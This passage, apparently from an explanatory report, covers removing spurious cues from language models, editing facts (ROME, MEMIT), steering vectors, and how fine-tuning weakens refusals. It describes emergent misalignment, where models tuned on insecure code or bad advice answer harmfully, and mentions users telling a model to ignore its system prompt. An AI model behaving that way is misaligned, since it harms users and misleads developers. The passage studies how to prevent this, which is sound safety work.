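3. Judge whether they belong to the task.
4. Remove the ones that don't.
5. Retest the model on new cases.

In a language model, each layer adds the numbers it computes to a running total called the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, explain that networks represent more features than they have neurons (the units that produce these numbers) by giving each feature its own direction in the space of possible activity, nearly at right angles to the others. A single neuron can therefore respond to several unrelated things, so reading the numbers one at a time rarely helps.

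If the developer already suspects a cue, the simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the model's activity. If a probe can predict the hospital from the activity at some layer, that information is present there, but the model may not use it to diagnose pneumonia. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say that probing studies found many kinds of information in models, and warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from these findings.

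A sparse autoencoder can turn up cues that nobody suspected. It is a second network that rewrites the activity h as a sum of a few features out of a very large set:

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a feature's direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error and the total strength of the features, so most f values are zero for any one input. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders with 64 times as many features as the activity had dimensions, on about 2 billion pieces of text. A person can then label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

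The causal test sets a feature to zero and measures how much the output changes. Doing this for thousands of features one at a time is slow, so Marks and colleagues estimate all the effects together from slopes. If the output rises by 0.2 for each unit of a feature, and the feature has a strength of 3, then setting it to zero should lower the output by about 0.6. They found these estimates generally good but too low in some early parts of the model, so they used a slower version that averages the slope over ten steps.

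### Removing a direction

Let u be the direction that carries the cue, scaled to a length of 1. The standard removal formula is:

new h = h − (h·u)u

The term h·u measures how much of the activity lies along u, and the formula subtracts that much. Suppose the activity has only two dimensions, u is (0.6, 0.8), and two X-rays from different hospitals produce the activities (2, 1) and (5, 5).

| | X-ray from hospital A | X-ray from hospital B |
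|---|---|---|
| Activity h | (2, 1) | (5, 5) |
| h·u | 2 | 7 |
| Part to subtract, (h·u)u | (1.2, 1.6) | (4.2, 5.6) |
| New activity | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |

The two X-rays differed only along u, so after the removal the later layers receive the same numbers for both.

Removal can also weaken features that the task needs. If disease points along (1, 0), it overlaps with the hospital direction u, and the formula turns it into (0.64, −0.48), which has a length of 0.8, so the disease signal loses a fifth of its strength. Switching off a feature of a sparse autoencoder is a smaller change, because it subtracts only f × v, the part of the activity that the autoencoder assigns to that feature, and leaves what other features contribute along the same direction.

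### Gender in a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues tested removal on a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses by their professional biographies. The classifier was a single trained layer on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested it on equal numbers of biographies from each combination of gender and profession.

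Their method, SHIFT, begins by finding the features that affect the classifier's answers. The researchers found 67 and, for each one, read the text that activated it most and looked at which words became more or less likely when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including features that promote female-associated language in women's biographies, and switched those off. They used no extra labelled biographies. The last column below shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% is chance.

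| | Profession correct | Profession correct, worst of the four groups | Answer matches gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| Classifier that sees only similarity to 20 job-related keywords | 83.3% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining on the original biographies | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen using the balanced data | 75.5% | 41.5% | 73.2% |
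| 55 features off, chosen using the balanced data | 88.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Classifier trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

People who read the features to choose which to turn off did about as well as a procedure that used the balanced labels, and better for the worst group. More surprisingly, the classifier did nearly as well as one trained on balanced data after it was retrained on the same biographies that had led it to rely on gender. The 55 features were still off during retraining, so it had to use what remained.

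The researchers also planned to run SHIFT on individual neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The test was fairly easy because it involved a tiny model, two professions and a cue the researchers had planted. Features for gender are also much easier to recognise than features for something like the noise of a particular scanner.

### Removing a direction during training

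Switching off a feature after training can remove part of the correct output, because the model may have learned to split its prediction between that feature and a valid one. Suppose a model's output is p × a + q × b, where a measures disease and b marks the hospital. The correct output is a, but a and b are always equal in the training data. If p and q both start at 0, ordinary training raises them together until each is 0.5. Removing b afterwards leaves 0.5 × a, so a diseased patient with a = 1 scores 0.5 instead of 1.

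If the developer instead holds b at 0 throughout training, p rises to 1 and q stays at 0. The developer can then stop holding b at 0, because the trained model does not rely on it.

Casademunt and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). The developer identifies unwanted directions with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most. The developer then uses the removal formula to delete those directions from the activity during fine-tuning, but not when the finished model is in use.

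One test in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The paper treats this as a case of shortcut learning. The people who built the insecure-code dataset asked for code by someone deliberately hiding flaws, so every example teaches both a task and a malicious character. In the original experiments on emergent misalignment, presenting the same code as teaching material largely prevented the wider misalignment.

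Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare CAFT with their own method, GRASP, on a coding model with 32 billion weights. The misalignment figures leave out incoherent answers. The task is writing insecure code, which is not a skill one would normally want to preserve, but measuring it shows whether the model still learned what its training examples taught.

| | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code on new coding tasks |
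|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 39.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

CAFT with principal components removed seven eighths of the misalignment but lowered the task score by 9 points. Sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret, but using them removed much less of the misalignment. The scoring rule also greatly affects the results, as including incoherent answers raises the misalignment figure for ordinary fine-tuning from 4.0% to 59.1%.

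In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned a general-purpose Qwen model with 32 billion weights on insecure code while removing the misalignment direction. Because any interference with training might weaken what the model learns, they compared this with removing a random direction. Across training runs, 0.8% to 2.0% of the model's coherent prose answers were misaligned when they removed the misalignment direction, compared with 5.1% to 10.0% when they removed a random one. In the run where they compared coding, the model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time with the misalignment direction removed and 10.4% with the random direction removed. The fall in misalignment therefore depended on which direction they removed, although removing the misalignment direction did not eliminate the problem.

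### Blocking the change instead of the feature

CAFT deletes a feature throughout training, even if the original model had good uses for it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues designed GRASP to keep the feature but stop fine-tuning from adding new reliance on it. The developer first fine-tunes the model as usual with LoRA, which trains small added matrices. For each matrix, the developer finds the single pattern that accounts for most of the weight change, then discards the fine-tuned model and starts again. This time, the training program subtracts that pattern from the gradient, the direction in which each training step would change the weights. The subtraction is the same as h − (h·u)u, with the gradient in place of the activity h.

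Nobody has to label the cue, but the method assumes that the largest pattern is the cue and not the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove when this holds. With plenty of training examples, the similarity between the pattern found and the true cue, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least:

1 − 2m ÷ (s × √r)

Here s is how strongly the average example pushes the model towards the cue, m is how strongly it pushes towards the task, and r is the number of separate directions over which the task is spread. If the push towards the cue is ten times as strong and the task covers 25 directions, the similarity is at least 0.96. If the two pushes are equally strong and the task covers four directions, the formula gives 0 and guarantees nothing. A developer who used GRASP on a simple, uniform task could block the task itself, so it is worth checking what the pattern does before removing it.

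*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that projecting misalignment directions out of the gradient during fine-tuning made almost no difference to misalignment. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights, fine-tuned on bad advice, gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time with the projection and 26.7% without it. This seems to contradict GRASP, but Nadaf found the directions in the model's activity, whereas GRASP takes its pattern from the weight changes. A direction that describes what a model is representing may be a poor guide to which weights training will change.

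### Wrong labels and hidden copies

People can mislabel a feature. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate how interpretable features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. Features that affected the profession classifier averaged 81.5, compared with 36.0 for its neurons. But a common mistake was to label a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlook the grammar, such as plural nouns. Removing that feature to make a model ignore politics would damage the model's grammar.

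A causal test rules out features that have no effect on the output, which matters in practice. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) selected 20 features of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each of which made the original model misaligned when strengthened and made a misaligned model behave better when weakened. During fine-tuning, they penalised any movement of these features in the harmful direction. Penalising random features, or those that had changed most during fine-tuning, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all.

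A causal test can't show whether a feature belongs to the task. People have to judge that, and the best check on their judgement is to retest the system. In the retest, the developer should look separately at the groups for whom the cue used to give the right answer and the groups for whom it gave the wrong one.

The autoencoder may also miss the cue altogether. In the SHIFT experiments, 1% to 15% of the variation in activity ended up in the error term, where nobody can label it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the profession experiment with an autoencoder specialised for rarer concepts. It reports better editing, and the specialised autoencoder's extra features accounted for some of the general autoencoder's error.

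A cue is harder to remove when the model can represent it in several ways, because blocking one of them may only delay the problem. Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked a list of features at one layer, which cut misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad training data and lowered performance on the trained task by about 4%. When they kept training on the same data, the misalignment gradually came back. It disappeared again when they replaced the activity at that layer with the original model's activity, so the signal was still passing through the layer, or arising before it, through features that were not on the list.

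Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw something similar when they blocked a direction identified from labelled answers. Misalignment rose from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two. With GRASP, it stayed at 0.0% after both two and three passes, which suggests that the choice of direction matters as well as the length of training.

Searching again for features to block is a partial remedy when misalignment returns. Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for new features in the model where misalignment had returned, and blocking the old and new sets together kept misalignment consistently lower. A developer should at least run the final test on the version to be released, since an early checkpoint may look much better.

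Removal after training has worked less well against emergent misalignment. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights of misaligned models, and none removed the problem. In one case, when Nadaf measured again, about 97% of the pattern had returned to the part of the activity that the edit was supposed to clear. Deleting the directions from the activity each time the model ran, which is closer to what SHIFT does, removed only 36% of the misalignment. Deleting them throughout fine-tuning had reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while deleting a random set of directions left it at 27.5%.

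### When the cue is useful

That last result came with a drop from 0.902 to 0.000 in the score for how well Nadaf's model had learned its narrow task, which was to give bad advice in one field. Nadaf measured both the task and the misalignment on the same scale, so part of the drop follows from how the score works. But it is also plausible that a model prevented from representing a reckless adviser cannot learn to act as one.

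Less drastic methods preserved more of the model's performance on its intended task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on subtly wrong medical advice, then rated from 0 to 5 how closely its medical answers followed the intended style. Deleting the cue while the model ran reduced misalignment on general questions from 2.7% to 0.3%, but the style score fell from 2.28 to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of 800 general questions. With GRASP, misalignment was 0.5% and the style score stayed at 2.28.

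Another test of GRASP, on a more ordinary problem, fine-tuned the same small model on financial advice from Reddit in which 70% of the posts leaned to the right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while fine-tuning with GRASP raised it to only 0.397. The score for the financial content of the answers, out of 5, fell from 1.69 before fine-tuning to 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP, so a developer who wanted good financial advice would have done better to leave the model unchanged or find better data.

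Whether a cue is wrong depends on the new setting, as with the blood tests ordered at 3 a.m. If the new hospital also reserves portable X-ray machines for people too ill to leave their beds, a model that ignores the type of machine will be less accurate there. Whoever judges the features therefore has to know how the new hospital works as well as what pneumonia looks like.

How the developer removes a cue matters too. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on bad medical advice and subtracted a fixed amount of the misalignment direction from its activity during training. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the version with 32 billion weights. Subtracting random directions did not raise it in either model. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the subtraction. If the developer keeps subtracting 3, the model can learn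 to add 3 back, and the extra 3 remains after the subtraction stops. The formula h − (h·u)u prevents this because it removes whatever the model adds along u.

### When removal is worth the trouble

If a developer has enough labelled cases in which the cue suggests the wrong answer, retraining is usually the better choice. In the profession experiment, training on balanced data did slightly better for the worst group than SHIFT followed by retraining (91.9% against 89.0%), without anyone having to train an autoencoder or examine 67 features. Retraining only the last layer requires just a small set of cases in which the cue is misleading.

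Some alternatives need neither labels nor access to the model's internal activity. Drake and Eberstadt used a method called inoculation, adding a sentence to the training examples that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to none in 800, and two further training runs gave the same result. The model also wrote insecure code less often when tested, about 10% of the time instead of 28%, so it had learned less of the narrow task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping training early worked for insecure code, where the model learned the task before the misalignment spread, but not for bad medical advice, where both happened at the same time. Ustaomeroglu and Qu balanced safety and the trained task better by blocking features than with inoculation or three other simpler methods, so blocking can be worth the extra effort.

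Removal has the clearest advantage when every available example contains the cue. This was true in the profession experiment, and it would be true for a developer whose diseased and healthy X-rays came from different hospitals. Removal also helps when nobody knows what the cue is, because reading a model's features can reveal a problem that no one thought to collect labels for. Both cases require access to the model's weights, which a hospital that buys a commercial product rarely has.

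The developer still has to check the result in the new setting, but can do part of that check without any diagnoses. If a few patients have had X-rays at both hospitals within a day or so, the model should give each patient nearly the same score on both images. If the scores differ consistently by hospital, the model is still using the hospital as a cue.

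## Editing facts and steering behaviour from inside the model

Besides removing an internal feature to take a cue away from a model, a developer with access to the weights can change a specific fact, such as a dosage limit, or push the model towards a general behaviour, such as giving cautious answers. Researchers call changing a fact knowledge editing. Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. Both methods are attractive for a new use because they need little data and are meant to change one thing while leaving the rest of a tested system alone.

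### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, the best-known editing method, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, "is in the city of", and Seattle. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps separate activity for each one. In each layer, a part called attention copies information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

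To find which of these many internal states carry a fact, Meng and colleagues use causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers store all its activity.
2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the subject is.
3. They keep the noise but copy back one stored state, at one token and one layer.

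If the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the third run, the restored state carries information about the answer. The researchers repeat the test for every token and layer.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that recovery came from the feed-forward networks rather than from attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject once the model has processed the whole name.

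### Writing a new fact into one layer

ROME changes one weight matrix, W, in one of those feed-forward networks. It treats the matrix as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of numbers that reaches the matrix when the model has just read the subject's name, and the value, Wk, is what the matrix gives back, including the subject's properties. The edit should return a new value for one key and disturb the values of all other keys as little as possible. The solution is:

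Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*]

- W is the original matrix and Ŵ the edited one.
- k\* is the subject's key, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name.
- v\* is the value that makes the model give the new answer. A search adjusts the numbers at that point in the model, without touching any weights, until the new answer becomes likely. A penalty stops the search from changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be.
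- C records how heavily other keys use each direction, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is a column, so Λ times the row gives a matrix of the same size as W.

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, because the denominator cancels. The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning it is a single column times a single row. It changes the output only along Λ, and the change is larger the more a key overlaps with C⁻¹k\*.

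For example, suppose that W returns every key unchanged, k\* is (1, 1) and the new value v\* is (1, 3.5). Other text uses the second direction more heavily, so C has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* is (1, 0.25) and Λ is (0, 2). The edited matrix turns (1, 1) into (1, 3.5), as required. A subject with the key (0, 1), in the more heavily used direction, gets (0, 1.5) instead of (0, 1), a small error. The error is larger for a subject with the key (1, 0), which gets (1, 2) instead of (1, 0), but few subjects have keys like that.

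The main test used false facts, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, because a model would not already produce them. An edit counts as successful if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows whether the model still assigns the true answer the higher probability for similar, unedited subjects.

| GPT-2 XL | Edit succeeds | Succeeds when reworded | Similar subjects still right |
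|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns, but its edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer to a question about Seattle's best-known landmark. The edited model also generated false details consistent with its edits. After the edit to Curie, its output described him as known for inventing the first vaccine.

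### Editing thousands of facts

A company may need to change hundreds of facts, and ROME handles one at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed a bulk version called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows, the two methods pursue the same goal, but ROME insists that the new key return exactly the new value, while MEMIT accepts the smallest total squared error over old and new facts together. The change to a matrix is then:

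Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts, one per column. R holds the differences between the values the developer wants and the values the matrix currently gives. C₀ has the same role as C in ROME, but it includes a constant that sets how much weight the old facts get relative to the new ones.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, so that no single matrix changes much. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it changes layers 3 to 8. The first of these six layers closes a sixth of the gap, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest.

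When MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, 98.9% of the edits succeeded, and 88.6% succeeded when the prompts were reworded. The model was still right about 73.7% of similar subjects, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures, no better than choosing at random between the old answer and the new one.

MEMIT made all 10,000 changes in one batch, but a company learns of changes over months. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-J one change after another. Other facts stored in the model slowly deteriorated, and eventually the model broke down. This breakdown came later with MEMIT than with ROME.

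### Whether the location of a fact matters

ROME edits worked best in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found the strongest effects. Both results are averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing effects with editing success for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Tracing located many of these facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. If tracing shows where to edit, each fact should be easiest to change at the layers where its own tracing effect is strongest.

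The tracing results barely helped predict how well edits worked. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly worse for facts with stronger traces. ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and reinforcing facts, in case location mattered more there, but tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

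Their suggested explanation is that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. They still see some value in tracing, because it pointed to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens.

Later work has mostly strengthened their case. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines the reverse inference, that a successful edit shows where a concept is stored. The experiment edited attention heads, the separate units that make up attention in each layer, to change the model's truthfulness. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five each worked as well as a larger edit to 16 heads. If five unrelated heads control truthfulness equally well, it is unlikely to be stored in one place.

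In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 1,000 facts at each of 160 locations in turn. Almost every location gave near-perfect edits, but edits in early layers carried over best to reworded questions, while edits in later layers did less damage to general skills. The best compromise was in layer 22 for this model and layer 6 for a Qwen model of similar size. Location therefore matters, but a developer has to find a good one by trying several and measuring the damage, rather than relying on tracing the fact first.

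### Facts that follow from an edit

Suppose the pharmacy chain edits its assistant to give the daily limit for a painkiller as six tablets instead of eight. Few customers will ask for the limit. A customer who has taken five tablets since the morning is more likely to ask whether she can take two more, and the edit is only useful if it changes that answer too.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test of such consequences, called RippleEdits. If an edit gives the singer Prince a new brother, for example, the model should also:

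- name Prince as a sibling of that brother;
- know the profession of Prince's sibling;
- name the new sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince;
- give the same answer for "Prince Roger Nelson";
- remember Prince's other siblings;
- leave Prince's mother unchanged.

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions that relied on facts the model already knew, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures. The editing methods still averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the kind of fact. Edited models nearly always answered correctly when a question used another name for the same subject. They did much worse on the logical consequences of an edit, especially for popular subjects, which have more connected facts to revise. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for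 popular ones.

The researchers got better results with a much simpler method, leaving the weights unchanged and beginning the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On a Llama model with 7 billion weights, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. Its failures were also safer, since 71% were statements that the model didn't know, compared with 45% for ROME. The rest were mostly wrong answers or unrelated text, which would be worse in a pharmacy than no answer.

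Newer methods on newer models have failed an even simpler test. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to answer that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English. The edited models also answered "English" when asked to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They did so even when the edit itself had stated that her mother tongue is *not* English. All nine methods failed this test on all four datasets. With every method, the edited models also did much worse when they had to judge the new fact true or false than when they had to complete it.

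Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits create a shortcut from the subject's name to the answer, skipping the words between. This is plausible because ROME takes its key from the end of the name, before the model has processed the "is" or "is not" that follows.

### Edited models under realistic conditions

Published success rates for editing are often above 95%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct models' wrong answers, then tested the models as they would any question-answering system. Average success on a 7-billion-weight Llama model was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual editing tests.

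Two features of the usual tests explain most of the gap. The test software feeds the model the correct answer so far at every step, so one wrong token cannot lead to another. It also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, while a customer would see the rest. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating his name. On a newer Llama model edited with ROME, letting answers run to their natural end lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 55.6%.

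Results were far worse after 1,000 edits made one at a time. A form of fine-tuning still got 40.5% of the edited questions right, while the other methods averaged 9.3%, with ROME close to zero.

The relatively good result for fine-tuning led some of the same researchers to revisit it in *Fine-tuning Done Right*. Earlier studies had trained a model on one fact until it was learned and then moved to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Yang and colleagues instead went through the whole list several times, as ordinary training does. On 1,000 facts, the success rate of one method rose from 75.3% to 99.7%. Training on several facts at once and carefully choosing which part of the model to change preserved more of its general skills, and the finished method sustained 100,000 edits. Its drawback is that each new fact requires retraining on the accumulated list. Editing then becomes a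 kind of fine-tuning, and a developer has to check for the same forgetting.

*HiEdit* (2026) makes edits one after another, choosing different layers for each fact. In its published examples, after 20,000 edits, a Llama model with 8 billion weights still gave correct answers for both early and recent ones, while rival methods often produced gibberish or the old answer. These examples show that long sequences of edits can work, but they are weaker evidence than a success rate.

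An edited model can also pass every usual test and still be worse at something else. Many assistants look up documents before they answer, and when a document conflicts with information stored in the model, the answer has to rely on one or the other. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, then asked it about unedited facts. For each question, the search tool returned a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one.

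| | General knowledge test (MMLU) | Correct answers with conflicting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 62.75% | 59.2% |
| Edited with gentle LoRA training | 62.75% | 47.1% |
| Edited with MEMIT | 60.5% | 45.4% |

In ordinary use the loss would probably be smaller, since most searches don't return three documents that contradict each other. But the pharmacy's assistant would need this ability when a leaflet and a newer safety notice disagree. Anand also found that three of the five combinations of model and method fell to the level of guessing on MMLU after 1,000 edits, even though the edits themselves still scored 100%. MEMIT badly damaged a Mistral model but left the Qwen model largely intact, so a good result on one model doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

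### Steering with a direction

The pharmacy may want its assistant to be more cautious in every answer about medicines. This is a change in behaviour rather than in a fact, so there is no single key and value to edit. Steering instead adds a direction to the model's activity.

To compute the direction, a developer collects pairs of examples that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible, such as the same question with a cautious answer and a careless one. The developer runs them all through the model, records the activity h at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

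v = average h over the cautious examples − average h over the careless ones

While the finished model runs, the software replaces h with h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. If the two averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), then v is (3, 0), and with α = 0.5 an activity of (2, 5) becomes (3.5, 5). No weights change, so the developer can switch the effect off at any time. Subtracting the averages cancels whatever the two sets have in common but leaves any accidental difference, so if the cautious answers are also longer, v will partly be a direction for length.

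No formula gives the right α, so the developer tries a range of values on prompts that were not used to compute v. They measure the wanted behaviour along with fluency and unrelated skills, and choose the smallest value that produces enough of the behaviour. That value applies only to the same model, layer and version of v. Doubling the length of v, for example, has the same effect as doubling α. When α is too large, the later layers receive activity unlike any that occurred in training. The model starts to repeat itself, drifts towards the steered topic whatever the question, and finally produces nonsense.

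Even a well-chosen α changes some answers much more than others. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of a cautious answer by 7.4 on every question. The rate of cautious answers would rise from 50% to 88% on some questions but only from 1% to 7% on others, and the pharmacy may have been worried about the second kind.

### Persona vectors

In 2025 Anthropic described persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. A developer describes the trait, and another language model writes pairs of system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it, and questions to ask under both. The vector is the difference in the model's average activity between answers that show the trait and answers that don't.

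Developers can also use the vectors for measurement, not only for steering. They can check how far a model's activity has moved along the flattery direction after fine-tuning or, before training starts, look for examples that would push it that way.

The most unusual use of these vectors is during fine-tuning, when the developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait. If the training examples are flattering and the vector already makes the model flatter, training doesn't have to change the weights to produce flattery. When the developer stops adding the vector, the model is about as flattering as it was before fine-tuning. This is the reverse of Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, in which training made up for a direction that they kept subtracting.

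Anthropic's researchers found that this method preserved general skills better than fine-tuning normally and then subtracting the trait while the model was in use. But it requires the developer to guess which trait the data will teach.

### Unfamiliar prompts, and the comparison with prompting

A developer who steers a model for a new use needs the steering vector to work on prompts unlike the ones used to produce it. Tan and colleagues examined this in 2024 across dozens of behaviours and found that the effect varied widely between inputs, even for a single behaviour. On some inputs, the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour it was supposed to encourage. Averaging over all inputs hides these reversals. Some of the variation came from accidental cues in the examples, such as whether the wanted answer was option A or option B.

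Steering vectors that worked well under the original prompts usually still worked when the prompts changed, but for some behaviours a reasonable change to the system prompt weakened them. Since a new use nearly always involves a new system prompt, the developer should measure the effect again under that prompt and count the inputs on which steering backfires.

Steering also has to work better than prompting the model to behave differently. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark from Stanford researchers, compared the two on Google's Gemma 2 models, using hundreds of concepts that the model had to work into its answers. Each answer earned marks for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. An answer that failed completely on any of the three scored zero, so a method could not win by forcing the concept into gibberish. Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning.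 Steering with features from sparse autoencoders did much worse, and steering with simple directions computed from contrasting examples also scored below prompting.

AxBench tests whether a method can add a concept to an answer when nobody is resisting. That is a fair test for the pharmacy chain's goal of a cautious tone, and for that goal the chain should start with the system prompt. The test is less informative about users who try to talk the assistant out of its instructions. Steering may be a useful addition to a prompt in those cases, because a user can tell the model to ignore its system prompt but cannot tell the software to stop adding a vector. This depends on whether steering works on the inputs that matter.

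With facts, too, it is better to try putting a document in the prompt before editing the weights. A dosage limit in a document is easy to inspect, date and correct, and the RippleEdits results suggest that a model infers the consequences of a fact more reliably when the fact is in its prompt than when it has been edited into the weights. Editing makes more sense when the model must run without documents or the prompt has no room for them.

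### Partial understanding

In their 2026 survey of more than 200 papers, Zhang and colleagues are optimistic about this kind of work. They propose that developers locate the components responsible for a behaviour, then alter them to improve the model. This is a sensible way to generate candidates, but Hase's results are a reason not to treat locating a component as evidence that altering it will work.

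Barez and colleagues are more guarded in a survey focused on AI safety. They ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and say it is not clear that current methods are suitable or sufficient for addressing the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. The risks they list include false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding, and they treat the study of internal mechanisms as one method among several.

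The editing method ROME works almost as well in layers where tracing does not find the fact being edited, and its success rate stays high even in models that can no longer answer general questions. It can still inspire confidence because its clear account of where facts are stored, its exact formula and its success rate near 100% seem to confirm each other. Developers should test an edited or steered model as a new version, however precise the change looks on paper, and include questions that the edit was never meant to affect.

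## How fine-tuning for a new use can weaken safety behaviour

Suppose the pharmacy chain takes a language model trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tunes it on thousands of harmless conversations between doctors and patients. The new assistant may know more medicine but also answer some harmful requests that the original model refused. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals even when the developer didn't intend it to. In later studies, the loss of safety ranged from almost none to severe, and some fine-tuned models became safer.

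### How much safety models lose

In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three small models with LoRA on harmless material from healthcare, law and finance, then gave each model 200 harmful requests. TinyLlama refused none of the requests even before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could not reduce its refusals. The table shows results for the other two models, along with their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. The figures after fine-tuning are averages of three training runs.

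| | Before | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, harmful requests not refused | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmful requests not refused | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, TruthfulQA score | 53.1% | 46.2% | 52.3% | 47.5% |
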